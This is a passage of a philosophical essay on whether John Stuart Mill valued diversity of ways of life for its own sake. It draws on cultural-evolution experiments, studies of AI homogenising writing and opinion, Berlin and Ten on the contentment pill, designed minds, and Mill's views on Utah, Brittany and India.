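The fully connected groups did better at first. Players quickly adopted any new ingredient that had worked for someone else, so the whole group soon followed the same path. On average, these groups stopped improving their remedies after only 35 turns. Six of the twelve reached the third ingredient on path A and four reached it on path B, but none reached both. Seven of the twelve divided groups (58%) reached both, and all seven then combined them.

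In three of the five divided groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so separation produced no variety to combine. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but after a visit the less successful players switched to the path that was giving better results at the time. They would later have needed the path they abandoned.

This qualifies the point about failed ways of life. A society that seems to have failed may have methods that later succeed when combined with another society's, which is a reason not to discard them too quickly. But this is still only a reason to preserve methods that may be useful, and detailed records might do that as well as a living society would.

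Because Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best remedies required both paths, their result cannot show that improvement works this way in real life. They discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map for the most valuable spot and could jump from any point to any other. A group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still reach a better one in a single move, so copying too soon did little harm.

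Constant contact between societies is the best way to find better values if a society can adopt a better way of life as soon as it hears of one. But if good ways of life take generations to develop, and the best ones combine parts of several traditions, some separation should help. Mill thought character could combine strengths in this way. He preferred Pericles to both the headstrong Alcibiades and the austere reformer John Knox, and believed that a modern Pericles would have everything that was good in Knox. But if Berlin is right that some goods are incompatible, in some cases two traditions will have nothing to gain by combining.

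The computer model in *Divide and conquer* gives some idea of how much separation would be useful. Derex and colleagues simulated 600 people who invent tools, copy tools from members of their own group with occasional mistakes, and sometimes visit other groups. To improve on a tool of complexity *C*, a person must already know at least *C*ʳ tools, where *r* represents how much invention depends on variety. When *r* is 1, improving a tool of complexity 5 requires knowing five tools, and anyone who has mastered that tool already knows that many. When *r* is 1.6, it requires knowing thirteen, some of which must come from other lines of development.

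When invention did not depend on variety, a single undivided population developed the most complex tools. At an *r* of 1.3, five groups of 120 people did best, and at 1.6, ten groups of 60. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because so few people learned each complex tool that a group tended to lose it. Frequent visits between groups also reduced the benefit of division, because the groups became alike before they had developed anything worth exchanging.

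Much of the harm from division in this model comes from forgetting. A society with complete digital records and AI teachers might forget very little, and could then divide into more and smaller groups with less harm. But the same technology would make it harder for the groups to avoid constant contact.

### Is AI making people more alike?

Over a billion people now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If many of them take their words and opinions from a few similar models, AI belongs on Mill's list of causes that make people alike.

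The evidence is clearest for style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much nearly 780,000 texts varied in complexity before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The texts were Reddit stories, local news articles, and abstracts of computer science papers. Variety declined after the release in all three groups, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Greater use of AI predicted later declines in the stories and the abstracts, but the link was not statistically significant for the news articles. Sourati and colleagues also had three models, all now old, polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The new versions mostly kept their meaning, but their complexity varied 21–50% less.

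What people say matters more to Mill's argument than the style they say it in. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found that AI had some effect on both. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas, although nobody had told it to favour Western examples. About half of the text that the Indians wrote with AI came from the suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans, and the suggestions made the Indians write more like Americans. This comes close to Mill's worry, because it removes a difference between societies. Still, people who accept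 the word "pizza" in a short online exercise may like the same foods as before.

AI may also affect whether people take a position at all. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model to use as they liked. Neutral essays were 69% more common among those who let the model write much of the text than among those who had no access to it. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. Participants who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it.

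A larger experiment found no such convergence in what people believe. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 among those who discussed policy, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Talking to other people apparently made opinions more alike than talking to a model did, since the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 when citizens earlier discussed the same proposals with one another in organised assemblies.

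Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall difference in how the six models, each from a different company, shifted people's views, and this result may matter more for the argument from discovery. If citizens of two countries consulted such models, each country could keep as much internal disagreement as before while opinion in both shifted in the same direction, so their mistakes would no longer be independent. The change might be for the better, since the shifts in the study resembled those that followed discussion among citizens. People who learn the same truth also become more alike, and Mill wanted good practices to spread.

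Researchers disagree about how similar the models are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study that had asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed just two groups, about rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models also produced sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many other images. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tested, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. The original study had collected no human answers for comparison, and many people would presumably also choose a river.

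*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) covers 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and finds a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The loss was larger in tasks that limited what people could write about than in open-ended ones.

Science is a better test of Mill's mechanism than essays are, because scientists are trying to discover things and copy what works. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyses 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But their work clustered in the areas with the most data, and the range of science as a whole narrowed. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that research using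 AI tends to be more novel as well as more cited.

Both findings could be true, because a paper can be novel even if its field is crowded. Both are also correlations, and perhaps the more inventive scientists were quicker to take up AI. If AI does help each scientist while narrowing the range of research, the early results will look good, as they did for Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, and any harm will appear only when progress depends on a line of research that everyone has dropped.

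## The contentment pill: did Mill value variety for its own sake?

Mill would probably have found these studies alarming, but it is less clear what he thought people lose when they become more alike. They might lose discoveries, control over their own lives, or simply variety. Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1959 lecture *John Stuart Mill and the Ends of Life* that Mill valued variety itself. According to Wolfson College, Oxford, an Everyman edition of *On Liberty* and *Utilitarianism* uses the lecture as its introduction, so some readers now encounter Berlin's interpretation before Mill's own writing.

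Berlin imagined a medicine that scientists had shown to make anyone who took it permanently content. He thought Bentham and James Mill would have had to accept it, because they recommended education and legislation as roads to happiness, and a pill would be a shorter and perhaps cheaper one. Berlin thought John Stuart Mill would have rejected it as degrading, because Mill believed that what makes people human is their capacity to choose their ends as well as their means.

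Mill never wrote about such a pill, but Berlin is surely right that Mill would have rejected it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He thought that anyone who believes this dissatisfaction makes Socrates the less happy of the two has confused happiness with contentment.

### What the refusal would show

People made permanently content by the pill would have little reason to make serious choices, and a whole population of them would probably become more alike. So we can't tell from Mill's refusal which loss he minded. Two variations on the case help to separate the losses.

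Suppose first that chemists make fifty pills, each of which produces a different kind of contented person, such as a gardener or a soldier, and officials hand them out by lottery. The result might be more varied than Victorian England, but Mill would presumably refuse these pills just as firmly, since nobody would have chosen their life.

Now suppose there are no pills, and everyone grows up free, with many ways of life in view. They think hard, try a few, and all choose the same one because it really suits each of them best. If Mill valued variety for its own sake, he should think this world lacks something good, even if it is fine on the whole. If he valued variety only because free people differ, he would be astonished and would look for hidden pressure to conform. But once he was sure there was none, he would have no complaint about how these people live. Berlin and his critics disagree,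 in effect, about what Mill would say of this world.

Mill also had a reason to refuse the original pill that depends on neither choice nor variety. He held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. No amount of chemical calm would then make up for the loss of poetry. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Mill used "pleasure" sometimes for a state of mind and sometimes for the activity that causes it. If higher pleasures are states of mind, a better pill might let people feel what Mill felt on reading Wordsworth without reading him. If they are activities, no pill could supply them. Either way, this argument is about the quality of people's lives, which does not require variety, since everyone could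 enjoy the same excellent activities.

### Why a life should be one's own

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill begins his case for individuality with three objections to living by custom. Customs are evidence of what other people have learned from experience, but that experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. They may also have interpreted it correctly but reached a conclusion that does not suit someone with an unusual character or unusual circumstances. And even when a custom is good and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of the abilities that distinguish human beings.

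Mill says that people who choose their own plan of life must observe what is around them, foresee where each course would lead, gather what they need to decide, make the decision, and have the self-control to keep to it. People who let the world choose for them need only the "ape-like" ability to imitate. Mill compares the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. He also thought that people have a character if their desires express their own nature, as they themselves have cultivated it, but have no more character than a steam engine if their desires come from somewhere else.

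Mill admits that someone might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way without using any of these powers, but he asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He uses the example of automatons to argue that even if they could do all the work people do, it would also matter what kind of beings did it.

The second half of the argument is about fit. When Mill says that a life is harder to fit than a coat or a pair of boots, he means more than that tastes differ. He thought people need different conditions in order to develop at all, as plants need different climates. A way of life that keeps one person's faculties in their best order is a burden that crushes another's. But fit alone would not explain why Mill thinks a person's way of arranging a life is best because it is "his own mode", whatever its merits in itself, since someone else could choose a well-fitting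 life for a person who had no views about how to live.

Mill counted running one's own life as part of living well, though his comparison with muscles might suggest that choosing is only a useful exercise. He calls individuality "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness" and complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in spontaneity. If choosing were only exercise, another pill could replace it by giving people excellent judgment and firm self-control without any practice. Mill would hardly have been satisfied if those people then let somebody else plan their lives, because he wanted people to use these powers in running their own.

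This argument leads to diversity only if we add the premise that people differ. A teacher who wants her pupils to do their own work will suspect copying if she receives thirty identical essays, because she expects independent work to differ. She need not think the differences make the essays any better. If Mill thought of ways of life the same way, he saw individuality as a constitutive good and diversity as its expected result.

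### Berlin's evidence

Berlin accepted that Mill went on calling happiness the only end, but thought Mill came to care most about diversity and fullness of life, and about the uniqueness of a person, a group or a civilization. If Berlin is right, Mill could give a reason to regret the loss of a civilization even if all its members were happy to join another.

Berlin's most explicit argument concerns opinions. Mill thought that even true beliefs lose their vitality if nobody challenges them, so people should invent opponents for any truth that has none. Berlin likened this to Hegel's claim that war keeps societies from stagnating. He pointed out that nobody needs to invent false sums to keep understanding arithmetic. If truths about human life were as demonstrable as arithmetic, inventing opponents for them would be pointless too. He concluded that Mill was really asking for diversity of opinion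 "for its own sake", and was using bad arguments to hide this, perhaps even from himself. He also thought that nobody who believed in simple, complete truths would speak, as Mill does, of "fair play to all sides of the truth".

This is less persuasive than it looks. In the same chapter, Mill treats mathematics as a special case because all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics people have to weigh considerations against one another, and someone who has never felt the force of the opposing ones does not know how much the winning ones had to outweigh. That may be wrong, but it is a real argument about understanding and does not look like a disguise for a love of variety. Mill also qualifies the sentence about fair play, saying that diversity of opinion is its only chance "in the existing state of human intellect". It is odd that he kept adding such phrases if he wanted diversity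 for its own sake.

Berlin could have found better support elsewhere. In his *Autobiography*, Mill describes *On Liberty* as a textbook of a single truth, the importance "to man and society" of a large variety in types of character. In the book's third chapter, he says that when people cultivate their individuality, human life becomes "rich, diversified, and animating". Mill probably did simply like a world with many kinds of people in it, but in both places he also mentions whom the variety benefits, or how. He says such a life gives people more food for high thoughts and strengthens each person's tie to the human race, by making the race "infinitely better worth belonging to".

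That last phrase is the most promising for Berlin, because it seems to be about how good humanity is as a whole. But Mill explains that a mass of people has more life in it when the individual "units" do, so the whole is better because each person lives more fully. The same explanation would apply to a million people who all lived fully in the same way.

Berlin's discussion of the pill gives variety a similar role. He says the more varied people's pursuits are, the richer their lives become and the more paths are open to each of them. If so, other people's ways of life are valuable to us partly because they are options we might take up, which makes them useful to our freedom.

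### Ten and the utilitarians

C. L. Ten agrees with Berlin that Mill valued something besides contentment, in a chapter on individuality from *Mill on Liberty* (1980; reproduced on The Victorian Web). Mill wanted people to have what he called "native pleasures", which Ten interprets as the enjoyment of activities one has freely and critically chosen. A pill could not supply these pleasures because they depend on choosing and doing the activity, just as the pleasure of having won a race depends on winning it.

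But Ten denies that Mill valued variety or eccentricity in themselves. On this reading, Mill objected to uniformity because he took it as a sign that something had suppressed people's natures, and he welcomed variety as an expression of individuality. An older critic, R. P. Anschutz, had accused Mill of thinking that people are themselves only when they differ from everyone else. Ten replies that people who reject a custom without thinking avoid choosing just as much as those who accept it without thinking. A person who considers the alternatives and decides that the customary life suits him best has done everything Mill asks. So it seems Ten's Mill should not object to a world in which everyone freely chooses the same life.

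Other scholars reach the same conclusion about variety because they take Mill's utilitarianism at face value. *John Stuart Mill: Traditional and Revisionist Interpretations*, a survey on Libertarianism.org, starts with an objection that the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen made in 1873. Stephen argued that if only happiness is valuable for its own sake, the value of liberty depends entirely on its consequences. The survey gives a modern version of this objection, asking how Mill could consistently object to the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens take a happiness drug much like Berlin's pill. Revisionist scholars such as Alan Ryan and David Lyons think Mill was more consistent than Stephen supposed. But they agree that for Mill only happiness is valuable for its own sake, so every reason for or against a policy must concern happiness. Diversity could then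 matter only as a cause or a part of happiness.

On Wollheim's reading in *John Stuart Mill and Isaiah Berlin* (1979), Mill has a utilitarian reason to refuse the pill. He argued that Mill gave priority to whatever people need to form their own conceptions of happiness. A pill that made people content before they had formed such conceptions would reverse that priority. This reason protects the conditions for choosing, but it doesn't guarantee that people will choose different things.

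James Bogen and Daniel Farrell, whose view Ten discusses, take Mill's "happiness" to mean the whole collection of things that are desirable as ends, which for Mill includes virtue, health and even money. Climbing a mountain can become such an end for someone who first wanted to climb it for the pleasure of seeing it in the moonlight. Variety would count too, provided that people came to love it for its own sake, as Berlin did. But Ten points out that many people also strongly want general conformity for its own sake. Mill knew this and gave their desires no extra weight. If the value of diversity depended on how many people wanted it, that value would change with public taste, which Mill was writing against.

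Ten concludes that Mill was not a straightforward utilitarian, which the revisionists would dispute. Their disagreement makes little difference to how many ways of life there should be, because neither side needs to treat variety as a good beyond the lives of the people who are different.

### Differences "not for the better"

Two sentences in the third chapter of *On Liberty* seem to answer the question directly, and they point in opposite directions.

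The first comes at the end, where Mill says that individuality will hardly survive unless intelligent people can see that it is good to have differences, "even though not for the better", and even though some may be, "as it may appear to them", for the worse. He qualifies only the claim about differences for the worse, so he says outright that a difference can be good without being an improvement, as Berlin's reading predicts.

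Ten's reading also predicts this. Mill is explaining here what it would be to feel the value of *individuality*. Suppose a woman leaves a comfortable village to live alone on a boat. Her life may be no better than her neighbours', and they may think it worse, but it suits her and she chose it. Mill can call it good that she lives differently, because living as they do would have meant giving up a life of her own. He then immediately warns that people soon lose the ability to imagine diversity, so a difference that improves nothing can still be useful as a reminder that they have a choice.

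The other sentence comes from Mill's praise of eccentricity. He wants exceptional people to act differently from the mass, and says that in his own time a mere refusal to conform "is itself a service". But he says that "in other times there was no advantage" in acting differently unless one also acted better. This is very hard to reconcile with variety being good for its own sake, because then acting differently would always have had some advantage, even if it was small or outweighed by other considerations.

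A defender of Berlin could reply that Mill was thinking only about advantages to society, and that something can be good in itself without being an advantage to anyone. That is possible, but the reply relies heavily on the single word "advantage". Mill also believed that some early societies had spontaneity "in excess", and that it was right to restrain it through law and discipline. His praise of eccentricity therefore looks like a remedy for societies that have too little of it, rather than a recommendation for every society.

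Ten's argument is more convincing. Berlin may well have been right about Mill's temperament, and Mill could have loved variety even though his theory values it only for its connection with something else. But his text offers little support to people who want to preserve many civilizations for the sake of variety itself. They would do better to defend the idea as their own.

### Mill's time limit

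Mill's discovery argument supports diversity only until people are "much more capable" of seeing all sides of the truth. This limit is vague, and he applies it to ways of acting as well as to opinions.

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that as people improve, they will stop disputing more and more doctrines, and that one could almost measure their well-being by the number and importance of the truths nobody contests any longer. He calls this narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable", and thinks it healthy when the opinions are true, though equally dangerous when they are false. Someone who valued diversity of opinion for its own sake would at least regret its decline, but the one regret Mill expresses is about understanding. When nobody has to defend a truth any more, people tend to keep the words and lose the meaning. His example is the Christians of his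 day, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed but took their standards of conduct from their class and nation.

Where dissent disappears, Mill wanted teachers to find a substitute for living opponents, as Socrates had done by questioning people until they saw that they did not understand their own opinions. He says the loss of such opponents, though no trifle, does not outweigh the benefit of general agreement. His search for a replacement suggests that he valued dissent for its usefulness.

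The limit applies to only part of what Mill says about diversity. In his passage on coats and boots, he says independence deserves encouragement not "solely" because it may lead to better customs that others can adopt, but also because people have a claim to live in their own way. He sets no end date for that claim and had no reason to, since it does not depend on anyone being ignorant.

Mill thought the end was at "an incalculable distance". People who expect superintelligence within a few decades may think it is much nearer. But his condition is that *mankind* become more capable of recognising all sides of the truth, and AI systems may become more capable while people do not. People would then hold true opinions on trust, because a system that had considered every objection told them it had answered each one.

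Mill discusses a very similar arrangement. The Catholic Church of his day let its clergy read heretical books to refute them, and expected the laity to accept the results. He asked how anyone could know that an answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show that it was not. He also thought this produced clever advocates rather than large minds. Under Mill's limit, the argument for diversity would lapse only once people could see for themselves why the accepted answers were right, even if a superintelligence were far more reliable than a priest and people had good evidence that it was.

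### Could AI finish the search?

Whether a superintelligence could remove human error about value depends partly on the kind of error. People are often wrong about consequences, and better predictions would help with that. For example, an accurate forecast of how New Harmony would turn out could have saved Robert Owen the money he spent on it. People may also be wrong about which consequences are worth having. A system better than any human philosopher might find arguments that settled such questions, but its conclusions would be hard to check independently. Several such systems might agree only because they had learned from the same human writings.

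Mill thought people could act without certainty, but he objected to deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side. He thought that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Value lock-in would end this invitation. Mill's argument therefore allows nearly everyone to agree, provided they have heard the objections and remain free to change their minds. If they lose that freedom, his argument counts against the arrangement even when what they agree on is true, because they would have no safeguard if it were false.

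Mill wanted people to prove the worth of ways of life in practice because in 1859 there was no other good way to find out. A computer model that could predict how a commune would go, including how its members would feel and what they would come to think of it, might make many experiments in living unnecessary for discovery. But if the model were so detailed that the people in it had feelings of their own, somebody would still be living the experiment, and the modellers would owe them some consideration.

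Even a perfect forecast might leave something out. Mill wrote that people cannot grasp the full meaning of many truths until "personal experience has brought it home". Suppose a busy lawyer learns from a model's forecast that she would care much less about her career after a year in a monastery. She now knows that she would change her mind, and perhaps that most people like her do, but not what she would see there that would change it. Until she knows that, she may reasonably wonder whether the year would enlighten her or just wear her down. She might learn some of this from a good explanation, and for many purposes that would be enough.

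A personal adviser with such a model would meet Mill's first two objections to custom but not the third. A person who follows good and suitable advice merely because it is advice has still not made a choice. People need not refuse advice for that reason, since Mill thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he treated custom as evidence that deserves some deference. He would be content for people to treat a forecast the same way, as long as they weighed it themselves.

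Individuality would therefore survive the end of the search for better ways to live. Ten uses the philosopher Basil Mitchell's distinction between the old liberalism and the new to show this. On the old liberalism, freedom is valuable as a means of discovering truths about how to live. On the new liberalism, there are no such truths, and freedom is valuable because it promotes ethical diversity, which is good in itself. If a superintelligence found the truth about how to live and convinced everyone of it, neither argument for freedom would hold. But Mitchell also describes a view on which people cannot live as moral and rational beings unless they make their own choices, whether or not anyone knows the truth. This view would be unaffected, and Ten considers it, along with the old liberalism, central to Mill's case for freedom.

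This gives diversity a lasting but modest role. Ten notes that Mill wanted a "variety of situations" partly because how genuine a choice is depends on the alternatives people can picture. Most people do not invent a way of life from nothing, so they need to have seen or heard of others. A free society therefore has a reason to keep some variety in view even when it has nothing left to discover. Variety is again valuable as a means, and how much of it people need depends on how well they can imagine ways of life they have never met. Mill was pessimistic about that, but he wrote before films and immersive simulations, which might make unfamiliar lives easier to imagine.

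### Minds made to fit

All of this assumes that people exist first and then look for lives that suit them. Designers who can choose what minds to create can reverse the order and make minds to suit a particular life. An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests something similar: if only feelings matter morally, people might be "trained, molded, even bred" to have the right ones, and drugs might control states of the soul. Berlin's pill changes people who already exist, whereas breeding people or designing AI systems would create minds that are contented from the start.

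Mill compared people whom society has deformed to trees clipped into the shapes of animals, and he thought that people who never follow their own nature end up with "no nature to follow". These descriptions fit the pill well, because the person who takes it had a nature that would have developed differently. They fit a designed mind much less well. Clipping stops a tree from growing as it otherwise would, but a plant bred to be small loses nothing by being small. Similarly, a monastery would not stunt a mind designed to flourish only as a monk.

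Mill also cannot object merely because somebody else selected the mind's desires. Nobody chooses the nature they start with, and he required only that people develop theirs for themselves. He could object to a design that leaves out the capacity to do so. A mind that could not question its way of life, or could not want to, would be close to his automatons, and its contentment would show only that the design had worked. He could also object to creating beings who could enjoy only simple pleasures, because he thought that strong and various desires make a person capable of more good.

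But suppose the designers avoid both faults. They create a billion intelligent, reflective minds that are all alike, with strong feelings and access to every pleasure Mill called higher. If these minds consider the alternatives and all sincerely choose the same way of life, Mill could say each has individuality. On Ten's reading, he would have no reason to think their similarity in itself makes the world worse.

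Mill's utilitarianism might even favour such a world. If one kind of mind could be happier than any other, in quality as well as quantity, then creating many different kinds would apparently mean less happiness. Ten discusses a related problem among existing people, that a utilitarian might sacrifice the individuality of some to increase total happiness. He answers that Mill's principle of liberty forbids this, because suppressing a person's individuality harms that person. This is a good answer for people who exist, but it does not help here, because designers who decide against creating a second kind of mind have not suppressed anyone.

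Mill would still have had a practical objection. A billion identical minds would tend to make the same mistakes, including any mistake about whether their way of life was best, and they might find it hard to imagine what they had missed. This is the argument from discovery again, a strong reason not to fill the world with one design while people remain unsure which is best. It would no longer hold if they ever had good reason to be sure.

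## Utah, Brittany and India: did Mill want distinct communities to survive?

Even if Mill saw no value in variety as such, he might have thought that a people with its own way of life has a claim to keep it. Three cases help to test this. He wanted outsiders to leave the Mormons of Utah alone, although he disliked how they lived. He was glad to see Bretons become French. And he worked for thirty-five years in the London offices of the East India Company, helping it to govern Indians who had never consented to its rule.

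### Utah

When *On Liberty* came out, the Mormons had been living near the Great Salt Lake for twelve years. A mob had killed their founder, Joseph Smith, and hostile neighbours had driven his followers out of their first settlements. Mill thought their religion an obvious fraud. Polygamy angered its British critics most, and Mill said nobody disapproved of it more deeply than he did. In his view it violated the principle of liberty, because it chained women and freed men from any similar obligation to them.

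Some of these critics said it would be right to send an expedition to Utah and make the Mormons conform. One writer called for a "civilisade", a crusade on behalf of civilization. Mill agreed with him that polygamy was a step backwards, but knew of no community with "a right to force another to be civilised". He gave several reasons for leaving Utah alone, which amount to four conditions:

- **Distance.** The Mormons had left the countries that objected to them and settled somewhere remote, and they did not ask other countries to recognise their marriages.
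- **Consent.** Mormon wives had married as voluntarily as other wives did, and the people who suffered from the custom had not asked outsiders for help.
- **No aggression.** The community must not attack other nations.
- **Freedom to leave.** Anyone who disliked its ways must be free to go.

Mill also credited the Mormons with being the first to make the land habitable, though Utes and Shoshones already lived there. He was more careful about consent. He thought that women everywhere were taught to see marriage as the one thing they needed, which explained why many would rather share a husband than have none. An Englishman who dismissed the consent of Mormon wives for this reason would have had to dismiss that of many English wives too. Later events partly supported Mill's view. Utah gave women the vote in 1870, and some opponents of polygamy expected them to use it against the custom. They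 did not, and Congress took the vote away from them in 1887.

None of these conditions protects the community itself. The ban on aggression protects its neighbours, distance spares outsiders from living beside a custom they hate, and consent and the freedom to leave protect the members. If Mill had wanted a distinct Mormon society to survive, he should have worried about peaceful attempts to dissolve it, yet he told its critics to send missionaries. If the missionaries had converted every Mormon within twenty years and the community had dispersed, Mill would not have objected, even though a unique way of life would have disappeared.

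In a chapter of *Mill's On Liberty* (Ten, 2008), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this passage sounds almost like an argument from sovereignty rather than liberty, and doubts how far it would protect a similar group in the middle of a crowded society. Sovereignty would give the community some standing of its own, but a community that must let every dissatisfied member leave has little sovereignty. Without that freedom to leave, Mill could hardly have tolerated Mormon marriage. He held that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because the sale gives up all his later freedom, whereas a wife who can leave has not given hers up. But a woman with four children and no money might not have been able to leave, since she would have had to cross hundreds of miles of desert.

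Mill ends the chapter by addressing the fear that barbarism, once beaten, might revive and conquer his own civilization. He answers that a civilization which could fall to an enemy it had already defeated must have become so degenerate that nobody would take the trouble to stand up for it, and that the sooner such a civilization receives "notice to quit" the better. This suggests he did not think a civilization should survive just because it is distinct.

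### Brittany

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill seems at first to give peoples a stronger claim. He says people form a nationality if they share sympathies that make them more willing to cooperate with one another than with outsiders, and want a government of their own. Where this feeling is strong, he sees a case for letting them govern themselves, since the governed should decide who governs them.

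He also thought free institutions "next to impossible" in a country of several nationalities. He argued that its peoples read different newspapers, follow different leaders, and fear each other more than the government, which can therefore play them off against one another. The army worried him most, because he considered its sympathy with the people the last protection against despotism. Soldiers fire more readily on foreigners than on their own people, so a government that kept its Hungarian regiments in Italy and its Italian regiments in Hungary could hold down both countries.

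This is an argument for having many states, and anyone who plans a world government should take it seriously. But it values separate states because they help to keep people free, and gives no reason to keep the peoples different. If Hungarians and Italians came to trust one another, it would no longer apply to them. (An army of robots would remove the protection Mill had in mind from every state, however united its people were.)

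Mill then turns to small peoples inside large states. He thinks it plainly better for a Breton or a French Basque to become a full member of the French nation than to "sulk on his own rocks, the half-savage relic of past times", and he thinks the same of the Welsh and the Scottish Highlanders. The benefits he lists all go to the individual Breton, who gains new ideas, equal citizenship, the protection of France and a share in its prestige. He does not consider what the world might lose if the Bretons ceased to be a distinct people.

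This is surprising from a man who had complained in 1859 that the English were all reading the same things. Mill argued that blending peoples does not extinguish types, because enough examples of each are sure to remain. It works "by softening their extreme forms, and filling up the intervals between them". He compared a merged people to a cross between breeds of animals. It would inherit the strengths of all its ancestors, and the mixture would keep each strength from growing into a related vice. So Mill expected blending to produce more kinds of people. France would still have a few Bretons and a great many Parisians, but it would also have all sorts of people in between.

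Whether he was right depends on how peoples blend. If each child's character is the average of its parents' characters, and parents pair off at random, then the variance, a standard measure of how much people differ, halves in every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth of it is left, and nearly everyone is close to the middle. But people might instead take over whole traits from either side, such as Breton songs and Parisian politics. With ten such traits, each with a Breton and a Parisian version, two uniform peoples could turn into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of person. A merged people could inherit every strength, as Mill hoped, only through this second kind of mixing, although "softening their extreme forms" sounds more like averaging.

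Whole traits can also die out if nearly everyone adopts the majority's version. French schools punished children for speaking Breton well into the twentieth century, and UNESCO now classes the language as severely endangered. Mill was too confident that enough examples would remain. He also underestimated how much people care about belonging to a distinct people. In 1861, less than ten years after the Great Famine, he wrote that next to nothing kept the Irish and the English apart except memories of the past and a difference of religion, but most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

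Mill did mourn one lost community, Greece, whose absorption by Macedonia he called "one of the greatest misfortunes which ever happened to the world". But he objected because brute strength had overcome a smaller and more civilized people. He was happy for France to absorb Brittany, which was also distinctive.

### Would Mill protect a minority culture?

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher known for defending minority rights, has compared Mill's views on small nations with those of Friedrich Engels. In 1849 Engels dismissed the Bretons, the Basques and several Slavic peoples as leftovers that history would sweep away. On Kymlicka's reading, Mill too favoured coercing minorities into assimilation so that each state would contain one nation. Beaumont (2021), in *Kymlicka's Alignment of Mill and Engels*, replies that Mill's principles rule this out. Under those principles, coercing the Bretons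 could be justified only for their own good or to protect others. Mill thought Europeans too civilized to be coerced for their own good, and he opposed forced assimilation even where a government might claim to be protecting others. But Beaumont concedes that Mill may have been willing to let minority languages and cultures decline through neglect.

A better argument against minority cultures comes from Mill's reasons for liking diversity. Waldron points out that Mill wanted people with rival creeds to challenge one another and give reasons for their beliefs. If people treat their customs as part of their identity, they may take any criticism of those customs as an attack on themselves, and their neighbours may stop questioning the customs out of politeness. A society of many such groups could be as stagnant as one where everyone conforms to the majority. Waldron admits that this is something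 of a caricature of how people belong to a culture.

Mill also saw no reason why human lives should follow "some one, or some small number of patterns". Waldron infers that people differ more than any set of ready-made cultures could allow for. If fifty civilizations each held their members to one way of life, billions of people would share only fifty patterns.

Tyndal (2013) makes the best case for the other side in *Culture and Diversity in John Stuart Mill's Civic Nation*. He argues that a nation's common sympathies are political, meaning that its people share hopes and expectations about public affairs but need not share a religion or a cuisine. Minorities would have to take part in the nation's politics and probably learn its language, and they could not govern themselves separately. Otherwise they could keep their customs, and the state might help them. Tyndal's examples of such help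 include the British law that lets Sikhs ride motorcycles without helmets and the seats reserved for Māori in New Zealand's parliament.

Tyndal also distinguishes a community from any fixed list of its practices, since a culture can change a great deal and still be the same culture. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of federal pressure, and Mormons are still a distinct people.

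Tyndal seems right that Mill's principles would let Bretons keep their customs if they wanted to. Mill seems less likely to have spent public money on helping them do so, given how pleased he was to see extreme types soften, and Tyndal grants that Mill never set out to defend multiculturalism. On Tyndal's reading, Mill would help minorities because their customs give everyone more ways of life to compare with their own, but he would refuse help to a group that opposed social progress, even if the refusal reduced diversity. Waldron also thinks Mill valued diversity only as a means to progress. So the two disagree mainly about how useful minority cultures are to individuals, and neither finds in Mill a reason to preserve a culture that no longer benefits anyone.

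### India

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill excludes children and "backward states of society" from the principle of liberty because he thought both needed other people to take care of them. He writes that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", as long as it aims to improve them and does so. Until people can improve through free and equal discussion, he thought, the best they can hope for is to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne. Akbar ruled much of India in the sixteenth century, so Mill did not think an improving despot had to be European.

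He had worked for this kind of government himself. According to W. L. Courtney's introduction to a later edition of *On Liberty*, Mill became a junior clerk at the Company's headquarters in 1823 and was head of his office by 1856. He left two years later, when the Crown took over the government of India.

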